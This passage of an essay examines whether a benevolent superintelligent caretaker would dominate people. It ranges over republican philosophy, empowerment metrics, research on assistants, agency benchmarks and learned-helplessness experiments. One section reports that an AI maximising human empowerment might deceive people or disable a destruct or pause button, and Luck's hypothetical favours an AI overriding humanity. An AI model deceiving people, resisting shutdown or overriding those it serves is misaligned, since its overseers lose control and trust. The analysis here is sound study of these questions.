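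Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Each of Sparrow's points seems to carry over. God's goodness doesn't give people control over what God does. God might consult them, but they couldn't remove God from power or face God as equals. Believers don't usually deny that God is an agent just because God cannot want to do evil, so an AI that couldn't want to be unfriendly might be an agent too. If Sparrow's argument works, people should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

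A relevant difference between God and the AI would block the conclusion, but Luck finds none and rejects the first premise instead. He imagines two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives people technologies that slowly make them decadent, and they decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people.

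So people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while leaving room for an AI that would interfere only when that was right. Such an AI would weigh the loss of freedom each time. It would not stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but it would stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks parents should dominate as little as they can. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

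Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for one, has written that he hopes there is no God and doesn't want the universe to be like that. Sparrow could also point out that nobody chose whether God exists, whereas people would be choosing to build their own master. That is an odd choice even for someone who wouldn't complain about a master who had always been there.

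A better answer is that Luck's example is about protecting others, which even Mill accepted as a reason for force. Stopping the attack would justify a powerful guard, such as Alexander's Night Watchman, but not an AI that moves a widow for her own good. Republicans also don't object to stopping terrorists or cruel parents, provided that courts and voters check whoever stops them. Luck's case is difficult for them only because humanity as a whole is the aggressor, so human checks would protect the aggressor.

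Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free, and Sparrow accepts that something might be worth that loss, but they disagree about how much the loss matters. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. His argument also makes everything depend on the AI acting for the right reasons, which is the dependence on another's will that republicans object to.

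Luck quotes a passage from Pettit's 1997 book in which Pettit worried that people might not be good enough to sustain the republic he described, and that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could.

### An AI that cannot want to do harm

If the AI cannot want to harm anyone and nobody can alter it, it isn't obvious that its power dominates anyone, because that power can never be misused.

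Pettit distinguishes between an existing agent that can interfere with someone if it chooses and the mere possibility that some agent will one day gain such power. The existing agent dominates that person now, however unlikely it is to use its power. The possibility that such an agent will emerge is only a risk, like the risk that a gang will form in a quiet town. An ordinary benevolent AI clearly already has this power, since it exists and could interfere tomorrow.

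It is harder to say whether an AI that cannot want to do harm is still a master. It has the means to hurt people and would succeed if it wanted to, but it could never want to, so we could say either that it can hurt people or that it can't. We speak in the second way when we say that a loving mother could never smother her baby, though she is strong enough to. If the AI's incapacity is truly permanent, the second way of speaking seems closer to what Pettit cares about. Nobody has good reason to fear a harm that can't happen, so the AI passes the eyeball test on that point, and Sparrow's remark that it could still eat people if it wanted to loses most of its force.

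But domination is power over someone's choices, and a well-meaning agent can override a choice without wanting to harm anyone. An AI that could never wish the widow ill could still decide that she would be better off in the care home. It would still dominate her in the one matter she cared about, where she lives, because it could move her and she couldn't stop it. That would give her good reason to defer to it on the matter.

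Fixed motives don't remove the problem either, even if they make the AI less of an agent than a person. Pettit gives the example of lifesavers who follow only ready-made plans, such as one for a swimmer caught in a current and another for a swimmer with cramp. They would still dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

To avoid dominating anyone, the AI would have to be unable to want to override people's choices, at least where nobody else was at risk. That is a much stronger limit than benevolence. Such an AI could warn and advise the widow, but it could never override her wishes for what it saw as her own good, so it would no longer be much of a caretaker. People would also have to know that the limit was real, or they would still have reason to be careful around the AI.

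Some philosophers would say the puzzle arises only because republicans set too high a standard for freedom. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes their objection that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. A rogue police officer or a mugger could interfere with almost anyone, but it seems implausible that this makes everyone unfree. On this view, people would lose no freedom to an AI that was certain never to interfere. They would lose a great deal if it often interfered for their good, but only because of what it did.

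Pettit replies that people have reason to complain about another's power over them, in addition to the chance that it will be used. His main support is the intuition about the kindly slave-owner, but this example may not show that power alone is objectionable. Real slave-owners die, run into debt and sell people, so their slaves are always in danger. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that slavery's wrongness is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that slavery is wrong for many reasons. The AI caretaker is supposed to be free of the dangers of a human owner, so the intuition that it takes away people's freedom may be weaker.

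This dispute may make little practical difference in ordinary politics. Moen (2020) argues in *The Republican Dilemma* that the protection Pettit asks for also promotes freedom in the sense of not being prevented from acting. But a perfectly reliable AI that never interfered would leave people with that freedom and without the protection.

### Kant and Tocqueville on benevolent rule

In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant described a "paternal" government that treats its subjects as a good father treats children who can't yet tell what is useful or harmful to them. The subjects have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant thought this was the worst despotism imaginable, because people who have only what a ruler grants them have no rights. He argued that each person may seek happiness in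 their own way as long as they leave others free to do the same.

The thought experiment assumes that the AI has excellent judgement and is certain to be kind. Kant would still object, because both qualities belong to the ruler. Pettit, in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, reads Kant as giving priority to freedom as independence, which is in effect freedom from domination.

Alexis de Tocqueville worried instead about a new kind of despotism, which he described near the end of *Democracy in America* (volume 2, part 4, chapter 6, 1840). He imagined equal and comfortable people who took little interest in one another, ruled by a vast guardian power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It provided for their security and pleasures and managed their business. It would have resembled a parent's authority if it had aimed to prepare them for adulthood, but it aimed to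 keep them children. It rarely forced anyone to act, but it covered society with small, complicated rules until the nation became a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd.

Tocqueville did not think elections would cure people's dependence on a caretaker government. He thought citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then return to it, consoling themselves that they had picked their own guardians. People who elected an AI president that managed everything might console themselves the same way.

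Tocqueville's objection, like Mill's objection to a good despot, depends partly on what such rule does to people. It wouldn't apply to a caretaker that trained people to run their own affairs and then withdrew, as good parents do. Kant's would still apply unless the caretaker gave up its power. But Tocqueville didn't expect people to be miserable. He thought the ruler would be happy for them to enjoy themselves, provided they thought of nothing else.

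### What Teslo and Zhou object to

The critics of handover in 2026 make some of the same complaints, and others that need separate answers. Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. This claim about freedom is close to Pettit's.

Teslo also asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Zhou makes the same point for himself, writing "I do not consent", and says he is speaking up now because his daughter is about to be born into a future someone else designed. A worldwide referendum might meet Teslo's complaint, but it wouldn't meet Zhou's if he voted no, and his daughter would have had no vote. Consent also wouldn't necessarily answer the complaint about domination. Even if everyone consented, they would not be free in the republican sense if they could never withdraw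 their consent, because they would still have a master, though one they had chosen, as Tocqueville's voters did.

More fundamentally, Zhou argues that there is no single human will for an AI to serve. He thinks every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, whose conflict is often productive. A permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He also believes that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first. The thought experiment rules that out for the AI, but his point about losers still applies, because an AI that cared equally about everyone would still have to decide between people who wanted incompatible things.

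Both writers also worry about meaning. Teslo has found no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines did all the work. Zhou describes a friend who had never raced the video game Pokémon Blue. The friend asked Claude to improve a record for finishing the game, and after a couple of days of prompts he had the world record. Zhou wants people to be able to perfect themselves in the future, and fears that they could become irrelevant.

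These fears are separate from the complaint about domination. They could come true under an AI that dominated nobody, and a caretaker that left people plenty of useful work might ease them without giving up any of its power.

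## The case for an AI that protects people's agency

An AI could be far more capable than any human, help people with almost everything, and still protect their power to run their own lives. It would tell the widow how likely she was to fall again, offer to fit a stairlift, and arrange for someone to come quickly if she fell. If she still wanted to stay in her own home, it would let her, even if it was sure she would be happier in the care home.

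A caretaker that served only a person's welfare might leave her a choice, but only for as long as having it did her good. People who want an AI to protect agency therefore make agency a separate target, so that the AI treats a loss of agency as a harm even when welfare goes up. They have to show why goodwill alone wouldn't protect agency, and how an AI could measure how much agency people have.

### How a helpful AI could use up people's options

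Many safety researchers call an AI aligned if it does what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this isn't enough, even if the AI is truthful, understands people's wishes and doesn't seek power.

A caretaker AI might judge its success by whether people approve of the results. But what people approve of depends partly on their surroundings, which a superintelligence would have great influence over. Someone with a few simple wants is easier to satisfy than someone with many complicated ones, so an AI that was good at earning approval could drift towards simplifying what people want, without planning to. People might not notice, because their feeling of being in control is unreliable. Psychologists can give people a false sense of control by priming them.

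Mitelut and colleagues illustrated this with simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four actions. In the simplest simulation, the actions paid 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so all four were worth the same on average. The person chose at random. An AI that learned by watching still rated some actions above others, because lucky and unlucky streaks affected its estimates. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it rated the 10-point action best 31 per cent of the time and the 100-point action only 18 per cent.

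In a later simulation, the AI recommended the action it thought the person valued most, and its influence made them value that action slightly more. This effect was 200 times smaller than the random influences on the person's tastes, but it added up because the AI kept pushing the same way, while the random influences partly cancelled out. The person ended up choosing almost nothing but one action. They also earned much more reward than without the AI, so the AI did well if satisfying people's wants is all that matters.

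The simulation could hardly have ended differently, because its designers let the AI make things attractive by recommending them and the simulated person never got bored. The simulation shows that a tiny, steady influence could be enough to narrow people's choices, but not that real AI systems have such an influence. Narrowing isn't always a loss either. Someone who tries four instruments and settles on the cello has narrowed their choices and may well have a better life.

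An AI that gave people what they wanted might not protect their agency. Most people want to stay in charge of their lives, but the AI could wear down that desire, as the monk's upbringing left him with no wish for any other life. Mitelut and colleagues therefore have the AI maximise both people's predicted approval of an action and, as a separate term, the total value of the goals that would still be open to them afterwards. A simple sum would let a large gain in one goal offset the complete loss of another, so they penalise any loss of value in a goal. No economic gain could make up for the loss if the penalty were large enough.

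However, their sum includes only goals that promote a person's well-being, and somebody has to decide which goals those are. If the AI thinks that living alone with steep stairs does the widow no good, it can leave that goal out of the sum and move her without lowering the total.

### Leaving people room to steer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, wrote a series of essays on "Fun Theory" in 2008 and 2009 about what a good future would be like and what would be left for people to do if technology could give them almost anything. One essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, is about the Culture, the fictional civilisation that Amodei has praised. Yudkowsky objected that the Minds do most of what matters there, so humans are hardly the main characters in their own story. He thought sharing a society with such superior beings might harm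 people even if the beings were kind.

*Free to Optimize* suggests an alternative that resembles the rule of law. A judge who decided every case purely on its merits might often reach a better result than one who followed precedent, but nobody could plan around those decisions. People need fairly stable rules if their own choices are to determine how their lives go. A superintelligence could improve the background rules, for instance by making accidents less deadly, and leave people to steer within them. It would make falls less dangerous for everyone instead of working out where the widow should live.

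In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argued that an extra option can make people worse off even if they never take it. A video game with a button for skipping every hard part would be less fun for players who had to keep resisting the urge to press it. An AI that offered to solve any problem at any moment might make ordinary life worse in the same way.

These essays describe what Yudkowsky values, and he did not test whether other people would thrive on the same things. His proposal also has the unavoidable drawback that an AI that keeps to fixed rules will sometimes let a person make a bad choice even though it can predict exactly how that choice will end.

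The capability approach to welfare gives a less personal reason for wanting people to have real options. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* He distinguished functionings, the things a person does or is, such as being well fed, from capabilities, the functionings a person could choose. Someone who fasts and someone who starves in a famine may eat equally little, but only the one fasting could have eaten. A measure of only how much they ate would miss this difference.

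The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the idea into a list of ten central capabilities that a just society should guarantee to everyone up to a minimum level. They include bodily health, play, planning one's own life and control over one's surroundings. For adults, she thought governments should generally provide the capability and let people decide whether to use it. If the AI moved the widow to a care home against her will, it would give her functionings such as safety, meals and company but take away a capability.

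Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities because he thought people should choose them through public discussion. Nussbaum's list would be easier for an AI to follow, but then she, or whoever edited the list, would partly decide what counted as a good life. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring people's influence on the world without specifying which kinds of influence matter.

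### Empowerment in bits

Altman and Brockman were using an everyday word when they wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment. The word also has a technical meaning, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* in 2005. They were looking for something that would be useful to almost any creature, whatever it was trying to do. Sugar helps a bacterium, social rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and all three open up more options. Players of the board game Othello also tend to do better if they keep more moves available.

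Klyubin and colleagues treated a creature's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and its later sensations as the message that comes back. Mutual information measures how much of the first message survives in the second:

*I*(A; S) = *H*(S) − *H*(S | A)

Here A stands for the actions and S for the later state that the creature senses. *H*(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H*(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the creature took. The result depends on how often the creature takes each action, so empowerment is the largest value that any pattern of actions could give:

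Empowerment = the maximum of *I*(A; S) over all probability distributions of A

A light switch that always works gives a person one bit of control, because it lets them choose between two outcomes, and a broken one gives none. A switch that does the opposite of what the person wants one time in ten gives only about 0.53 bits, so a little unreliability removes nearly half their control.

In a deterministic world, where the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) includes a short proof. The actions fully determine the final state, so *H*(S | A) is zero. That leaves only the uncertainty about the final state, which is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely. The person can make them equally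 likely by picking one way of reaching each state and choosing among these at random.

Suppose caretaker A always gives the widow the best possible outcome, which is worth 10 units of welfare to her. Whatever she does, she ends up in the same state, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. Caretaker B leaves her eight reachable states. She sometimes chooses badly, so her expected welfare is only 9, but she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If *w* is the weight that designers give to each bit, the scores are:

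Caretaker A: 10 + 0*w* = 10

Caretaker B: 9 + 3*w*

B wins if 3*w* is greater than 1, so *w* must exceed 1/3. A weight of 0.3 would produce a caretaker that left the widow no choices, while a weight of 0.4 would produce one that left her eight. The theory doesn't specify the right weight.

The logarithm also makes each additional option add less than the last. Going from one option to two adds one bit, and so does going from eight to sixteen. Suppose a caretaker C offered sixteen states but her expected welfare fell to 8.5. C would beat B only if *w* exceeded 1/2, so at a weight of 0.4 the AI would stop at eight states.

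### What the bits leave out

The measure treats a choice among eight flavours of ice cream as equal to a choice among eight careers, because both give a person three bits, although the choice of career clearly matters more. The AI could count all the flavours as one outcome, but then it would need a view about which differences are trivial. The measure was attractive because it seemed not to need such views.

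An AI could also give people only the appearance of control. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately counted only influence that a creature can perceive. A creature in complete darkness that can make a flash of light gets credit for the flash even if it is useless. By the same reasoning, the widow would get credit for three bits of control if an AI gave her a control panel with eight settings and eight convincing displays, none of which did anything in the house.

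*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) distinguishes an agent's influence on what it perceives from its influence on the whole world. Measuring influence on the whole world would expose the false control panel, but it would also count effects the widow could never notice, such as which way a dust particle moved when she sat down.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. It might let her choose any of eight care homes this week, then move her to a predetermined one next month regardless of her choice. Her empowerment would be three bits if measured one week ahead and zero if measured two months ahead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticizes empowerment more generally for missing important information about an agent's control beyond its immediate surroundings.

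Republicans would also object that the formula gives slaves the same score as free people in the same circumstances if their master is kindly and never interferes, because both groups can reach the same number of states. Empowerment measures what people can do while the AI continues to behave as it does, and doesn't account for the AI's power to behave differently.

### Assistants trained to empower people

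Despite these faults, empowerment has one great practical advantage. An AI can try to increase it without knowing what a person wants. Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this in *AvE* (2020) by giving people a computer copilot for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The copilot learned to keep the craft stable without being told to, presumably because a stable craft can go in more directions. On average, players felt more in control than with an ordinary copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also showed limits to assistance based on empowerment alone.

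*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a way to learn a measure of empowerment from experience. Roughly, the AI earned a reward when knowing what the person had just done made it easier to predict what would happen later. The method uses "effective" empowerment, which measures the influence people have when they behave as usual rather than the most influence they could have.

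Oddly, this change means that someone who always does the same thing has no effective empowerment, because actions that never vary carry no information. By this measure, the widow's firmness about staying at home makes her less empowered than someone who decides by tossing a coin.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to computer programming. Coding assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix the code that was based on a wrong guess. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of text was in existing programs. They trained an assistant to write the longest stretch whose estimated likelihood was high enough, and then stop. In theory, the assistant would write the routine code and return control to the programmer when there was a decision to make.

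They first tested this with another language model in place of the human programmer. On average, the new assistant almost tripled the success rate compared with a more conventionally trained one. They then asked 18 people to work with two assistants for 15 minutes each, without telling them which was which. The comparison assistant could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time.

About 78 per cent of the participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more than the other one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Slightly more people found its suggestions relevant, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

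A small group of programmers liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but the researchers tested only short competition problems and did not measure whether the programmers had more control over the finished program.

This method would be harder to use with a superintelligence. The assistant leaves a decision to the person when it can't predict what they will do, but a superintelligence could predict far more. It might correctly complete nearly everything the widow was about to do and leave her only the choices she would have made almost at random. Ellis and colleagues expect that future assistants could take predictable actions automatically in many other areas. This would save people a lot of tedious work. But people's most predictable decisions include some of those they care about most, such as whether to stay married, and they may want to make these themselves.

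### When one person's control costs another's

A caretaker would also have to look after people who get in each other's way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contained an assistant, the user it was supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they succeeded.

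The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over where they would be three steps later than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

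| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some blocked a passage or stood on the bystander's target. When the bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed them by accidentally moving the box, so this neglect counts as disempowerment.

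The assistants that could freeze the bystander behaved very differently depending on their training. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistants that maximised empowerment had already allowed for random movements by the bystander in their calculations, so they had less reason to freeze anyone. More capable assistants therefore did not always do more damage.

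Training an assistant to help everyone seems an obvious remedy. Yang and colleagues trained one to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, and tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user now reached significantly fewer targets. It gave both people equal weight, and the researchers point out that there is no agreed answer to whom an assistant should put first.

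### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for an AI that serves many people. They count goals instead of states. The AI doesn't guess what a person wants. It considers a wide range of things she might want and estimates her chance of achieving each one if she tried, taking account of her mistakes, what she knows and how other people behave. With the settings they used in their experiment, her power in bits is:

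*W* = log₂ (*V*₁² + *V*₂² + *V*₃² + …)

Each *V* is her chance of achieving one of the goals. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. If she can achieve either of two goals for certain, the squares sum to 2 and she has one bit. If she has a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals, the squares sum to only 1 and she has zero bits.

Because the AI allows for people's mistakes, it limits the number of options it offers them. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is roughly *e*^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person picks the action that suits her goal. If β is 2, the AI should offer about six options, and if β is 3, about nineteen. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about harmful options, though it addresses only confusion, not temptation.

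They also tried to stop the AI from taking power from one person to give it to another. Each person adds a penalty of 1/2^*W* to the AI's calculation, where *W* is their power in bits, so a person with no bits adds 1, with one bit a half, and with two bits a quarter. Two people with at least one bit each add at most 1 together. If the AI takes away the first person's only bit, that person alone adds 1, and the second person still adds something, however powerful they become. The total penalty then rises above 1, which gives the AI a reason not to take the bit.

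This guarantee protects only a person's last choice between two options. The widow has other choices, such as what to eat, so the guarantee wouldn't stop the AI from taking away her choice of home.

Heitzig and Potham's AI also looks ahead. Before giving someone the means to hurt themselves, it would weigh the power they would gain now against the power they would lose through an injury, and it would provide the means only if it thought them rational enough to avoid the harm. A broken hip would take away many of the widow's options, and death would take away all of them, so an AI that protected her long-term power might move her to the care home after all. To prevent this, its designers would have to protect people's present choices even when those choices endanger later ones, which a single total of power over time doesn't do.

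Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and a target. Although the AI didn't know about the target, in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The problem was very simple and involved only one person, and Heitzig and Potham ask other researchers to look for faults before anyone relies on the method.

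Proponents of this approach have already found some problems with it. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them cooperate less well. It might disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help for good. It might even disable the pause button if it thought it was empowering people a great deal. So an AI that values human agency won't necessarily accept human oversight.

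### Testing how AI systems treat people's agency

Researchers can already check whether chatbots support users' agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated messages for each: asking clarifying questions, respecting unusual values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Another language model scored the replies, taking off points for specific faults, such as giving the full answer to a student who had asked only for guidance.

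The average scores ranged from 24 per cent for asking clarifying questions to 42 per cent for respecting unusual values. In a typical test of values, a user had an odd preference, for example about palindromes, that conflicted with making money, and the model lost points if it pushed the user towards the money. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on respecting unusual values, with 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored only 3.5 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user. Like many other models, it hesitated but then recommended what to do.

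More capable models did not consistently do better. Several of the newest models in the study asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on keeping social boundaries and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7 per cent. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

To check the scoring, the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. The main scoring model's ratings agreed moderately with the average human judgement, and more closely than individual people's judgements agreed with one another. People evidently have different ideas of what supporting someone's agency involves.

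The benchmark also assumes that a chatbot shouldn't make important decisions for people after one short message. That makes sense for the models in the study, which knew almost nothing about the user. But someone who wanted a caretaker would say that a superintelligence that knew the user well shouldn't lose points for deciding. A high score shows that a model follows a particular idea of respect, but it doesn't show whether people would live better if a far wiser AI followed it too.

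Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, proposed a test for AI systems that are far superior to those around them. They call it the Shepherd Test because it looks at whether an AI treats weaker beings as people treat animals. They suggest, for instance, observing whether a household robot that shares a home with a simpler cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet looks after them, controls them or uses them for its own purposes, and whether it can justify what it does.

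It isn't clear what passing the test would mean. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that passes would recognise the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. But their formal criterion requires high scores for controlling weaker agents, using them and self-preservation, and a limited amount of care, so an AI that gave people back control over their lives might fail. The criterion would be better at detecting that an AI had become people's caretaker than at showing that they were doing well.

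### Guidance that people choose

An AI that protects agency can still care how people's lives go. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and said much less about living well. The contributors, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, want AI that stays safe and also actively supports human flourishing. Such an AI would allow for different ideas of a good life and let users decide what a good life means for them.

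They recognise that this could easily become paternalism. An AI could nudge people towards one built-in view of the good life and present this as kindness. They answer that people should choose the goals the AI helps them pursue. In "consented guidance", a user who wants to drink less might ask the AI to remind them of this in the evening, when they are likely to want a drink. In "technocratic imposition", the AI or its makers decide that the user should drink less.

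This distinction is useful for the widow, who might well agree to daily reminders to use the stairlift. It is less useful if the AI has helped form the wishes that people then ask it to serve, as Mitelut and colleagues fear. People could also choose guidance so complete that the AI ran their lives. Laukkonen and colleagues want users to keep the right to choose their own targets, and a person who couldn't later change their mind would have lost that right.

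AI companies have written some of these ideas into the rules they give their models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to care about their long-term well-being. These aims conflict when someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves. Anthropic thinks Claude should then generally lean towards the person's autonomy. The widow's decision to stay at home is a similar case. Anthropic also accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

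OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the late 2025 versions, the company tells its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda. A model may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's long-term interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

Both companies wrote these rules for assistants that a person can ignore or switch off. A model can leave the decision to the widow at little risk to anyone else, since it has no power to move her. Anthropic is also cautious partly because nobody can yet verify an AI's values, and it expects to give its models more independence as trust grows. If people could be certain of the AI's goodwill, that reason would disappear. But in the same document, Anthropic warns against giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could never take back, and it wants to avoid granting such power now wherever possible.

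## Does lack of control harm a well-treated animal?

Suppose two rats live in identical cages and eat the same food at the same times. One rat gets its food by pressing a lever. The other gets a pellet whenever the first rat presses, and its own lever does nothing. If a life goes well because of the good things in it, both rats should do equally well, no matter which one caused the food to arrive. By the same reasoning, a caretaker AI that gave people everything they needed could make all their decisions without harming them.

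If the rat with the useless lever does worse, that reasoning fails. Experiments can only measure the effects of control, so they can't settle whether control is good in itself. But even a caretaker that cared only about pleasure would need to know those effects.

### Separating control from what it brings

The psychologists Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave a precise definition of control. An animal has control over an outcome if there is something it can do, or refrain from doing, that changes how likely the outcome is:

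P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

For example, if food arrives half the time when a rat presses a lever and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, the rat has some control over its food. If food arrives half the time either way, pressing makes no difference. When the same is true of everything else the rat could do, it has no control over its food. So a hungry animal may have more control over its food than a very well-fed one, which may have none.

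Animals with more control usually get better outcomes too, because they use their control to get what they want. Pairing animals like the two rats keeps the outcomes equal. Psychologists call this a yoked design, and the animal without control is yoked to the other. Researchers usually add a group of animals that experience none of the events, so they can tell whether having control helped some animals or lacking it harmed others.

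The design works only if the animals are alike to begin with. In 1958 Joseph Brady and colleagues gave electric shocks to eight monkeys. Four "executives" could prevent the shocks by pressing a bar, and their four yoked partners had no control. The executives developed stomach ulcers and died, while their partners did not. But as Maier and Seligman point out, Brady had started all eight monkeys on the bar and made the first four to press it the executives. More emotional monkeys may start pressing sooner, so the executives may have been more prone to ulcers from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show that control is a burden a kind caretaker might lift. When Jay Weiss later assigned rats to the groups at random, those with control had fewer and milder ulcers than their yoked partners, which also lost more weight and drank less.

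### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

The best-known yoked experiment grew out of an accidental finding in the 1960s, when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania found that dogs they had trained with unavoidable shocks later failed to learn a very easy escape.

To study this failure, Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them shocks they could not stop. The next day they put each dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. Ten seconds after the lights dimmed, a shock came through the floor. It lasted until the dog jumped the barrier, or for 50 seconds if it didn't. Of eight dogs with no earlier shocks, one never escaped a shock in ten trials. In each of three groups of eight dogs shocked in the hammock, three to five never escaped.

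These dogs could jump, and some crossed the barrier between trials. They also hadn't learned a movement in the hammock that later interfered with jumping, because dogs paralysed there with the drug curare failed in the same way. But the study had no yoked group, so the shocks, rather than the lack of control, might have caused the failure.

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) added the missing comparison. Eight dogs could end each of 64 shocks in the hammock by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight yoked dogs also received 64 shocks, each as long as the first group's average for that shock. Pressing the panel did not end the yoked dogs' shocks, and they typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Another eight dogs received no shocks in the hammock. A day later, each dog had ten chances to escape in the box.

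| Experience in the hammock | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Average number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shocks the dog could stop | 0 of 8 | 2.63 |
| Shocks the dog could not stop | 6 of 8 | 7.25 |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.25 |

The dogs that could stop the shocks later escaped about as well as dogs that had never been in the hammock. By this test, being unable to stop the shocks caused the harm. Psychologists call the result learned helplessness, meaning passivity and poor learning after bad events the animal could not control.

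The effect was strong but not universal. Maier and Seligman reported that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly two thirds became helpless and the rest seemed completely normal. The helplessness also wore off in some conditions. Overmier and Seligman found none in dogs first tested 48 hours after the shocks. But when Seligman and Maier retested their six helpless dogs a week after the dogs had failed in the box, five still failed every time.

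Earlier control gave lasting protection. In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. They later escaped normally, and while in the hammock they pressed the panels more than dogs without that experience, though pressing had no effect. Nine others received their first shocks in the same box but couldn't stop them, and this gave them no protection. Having been able to stop shocks before evidently made dogs keep trying.

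### What the brain learns

Maier and Seligman at first thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. A dog that expected this would have little reason to try to escape, and if it jumped the barrier by chance, it would have trouble noticing that the jump had worked. Helpless dogs did sometimes escape once and then go back to sitting through the shocks.

In 2016 they reversed their theory, concluding that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, most of it from male rats that could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel.

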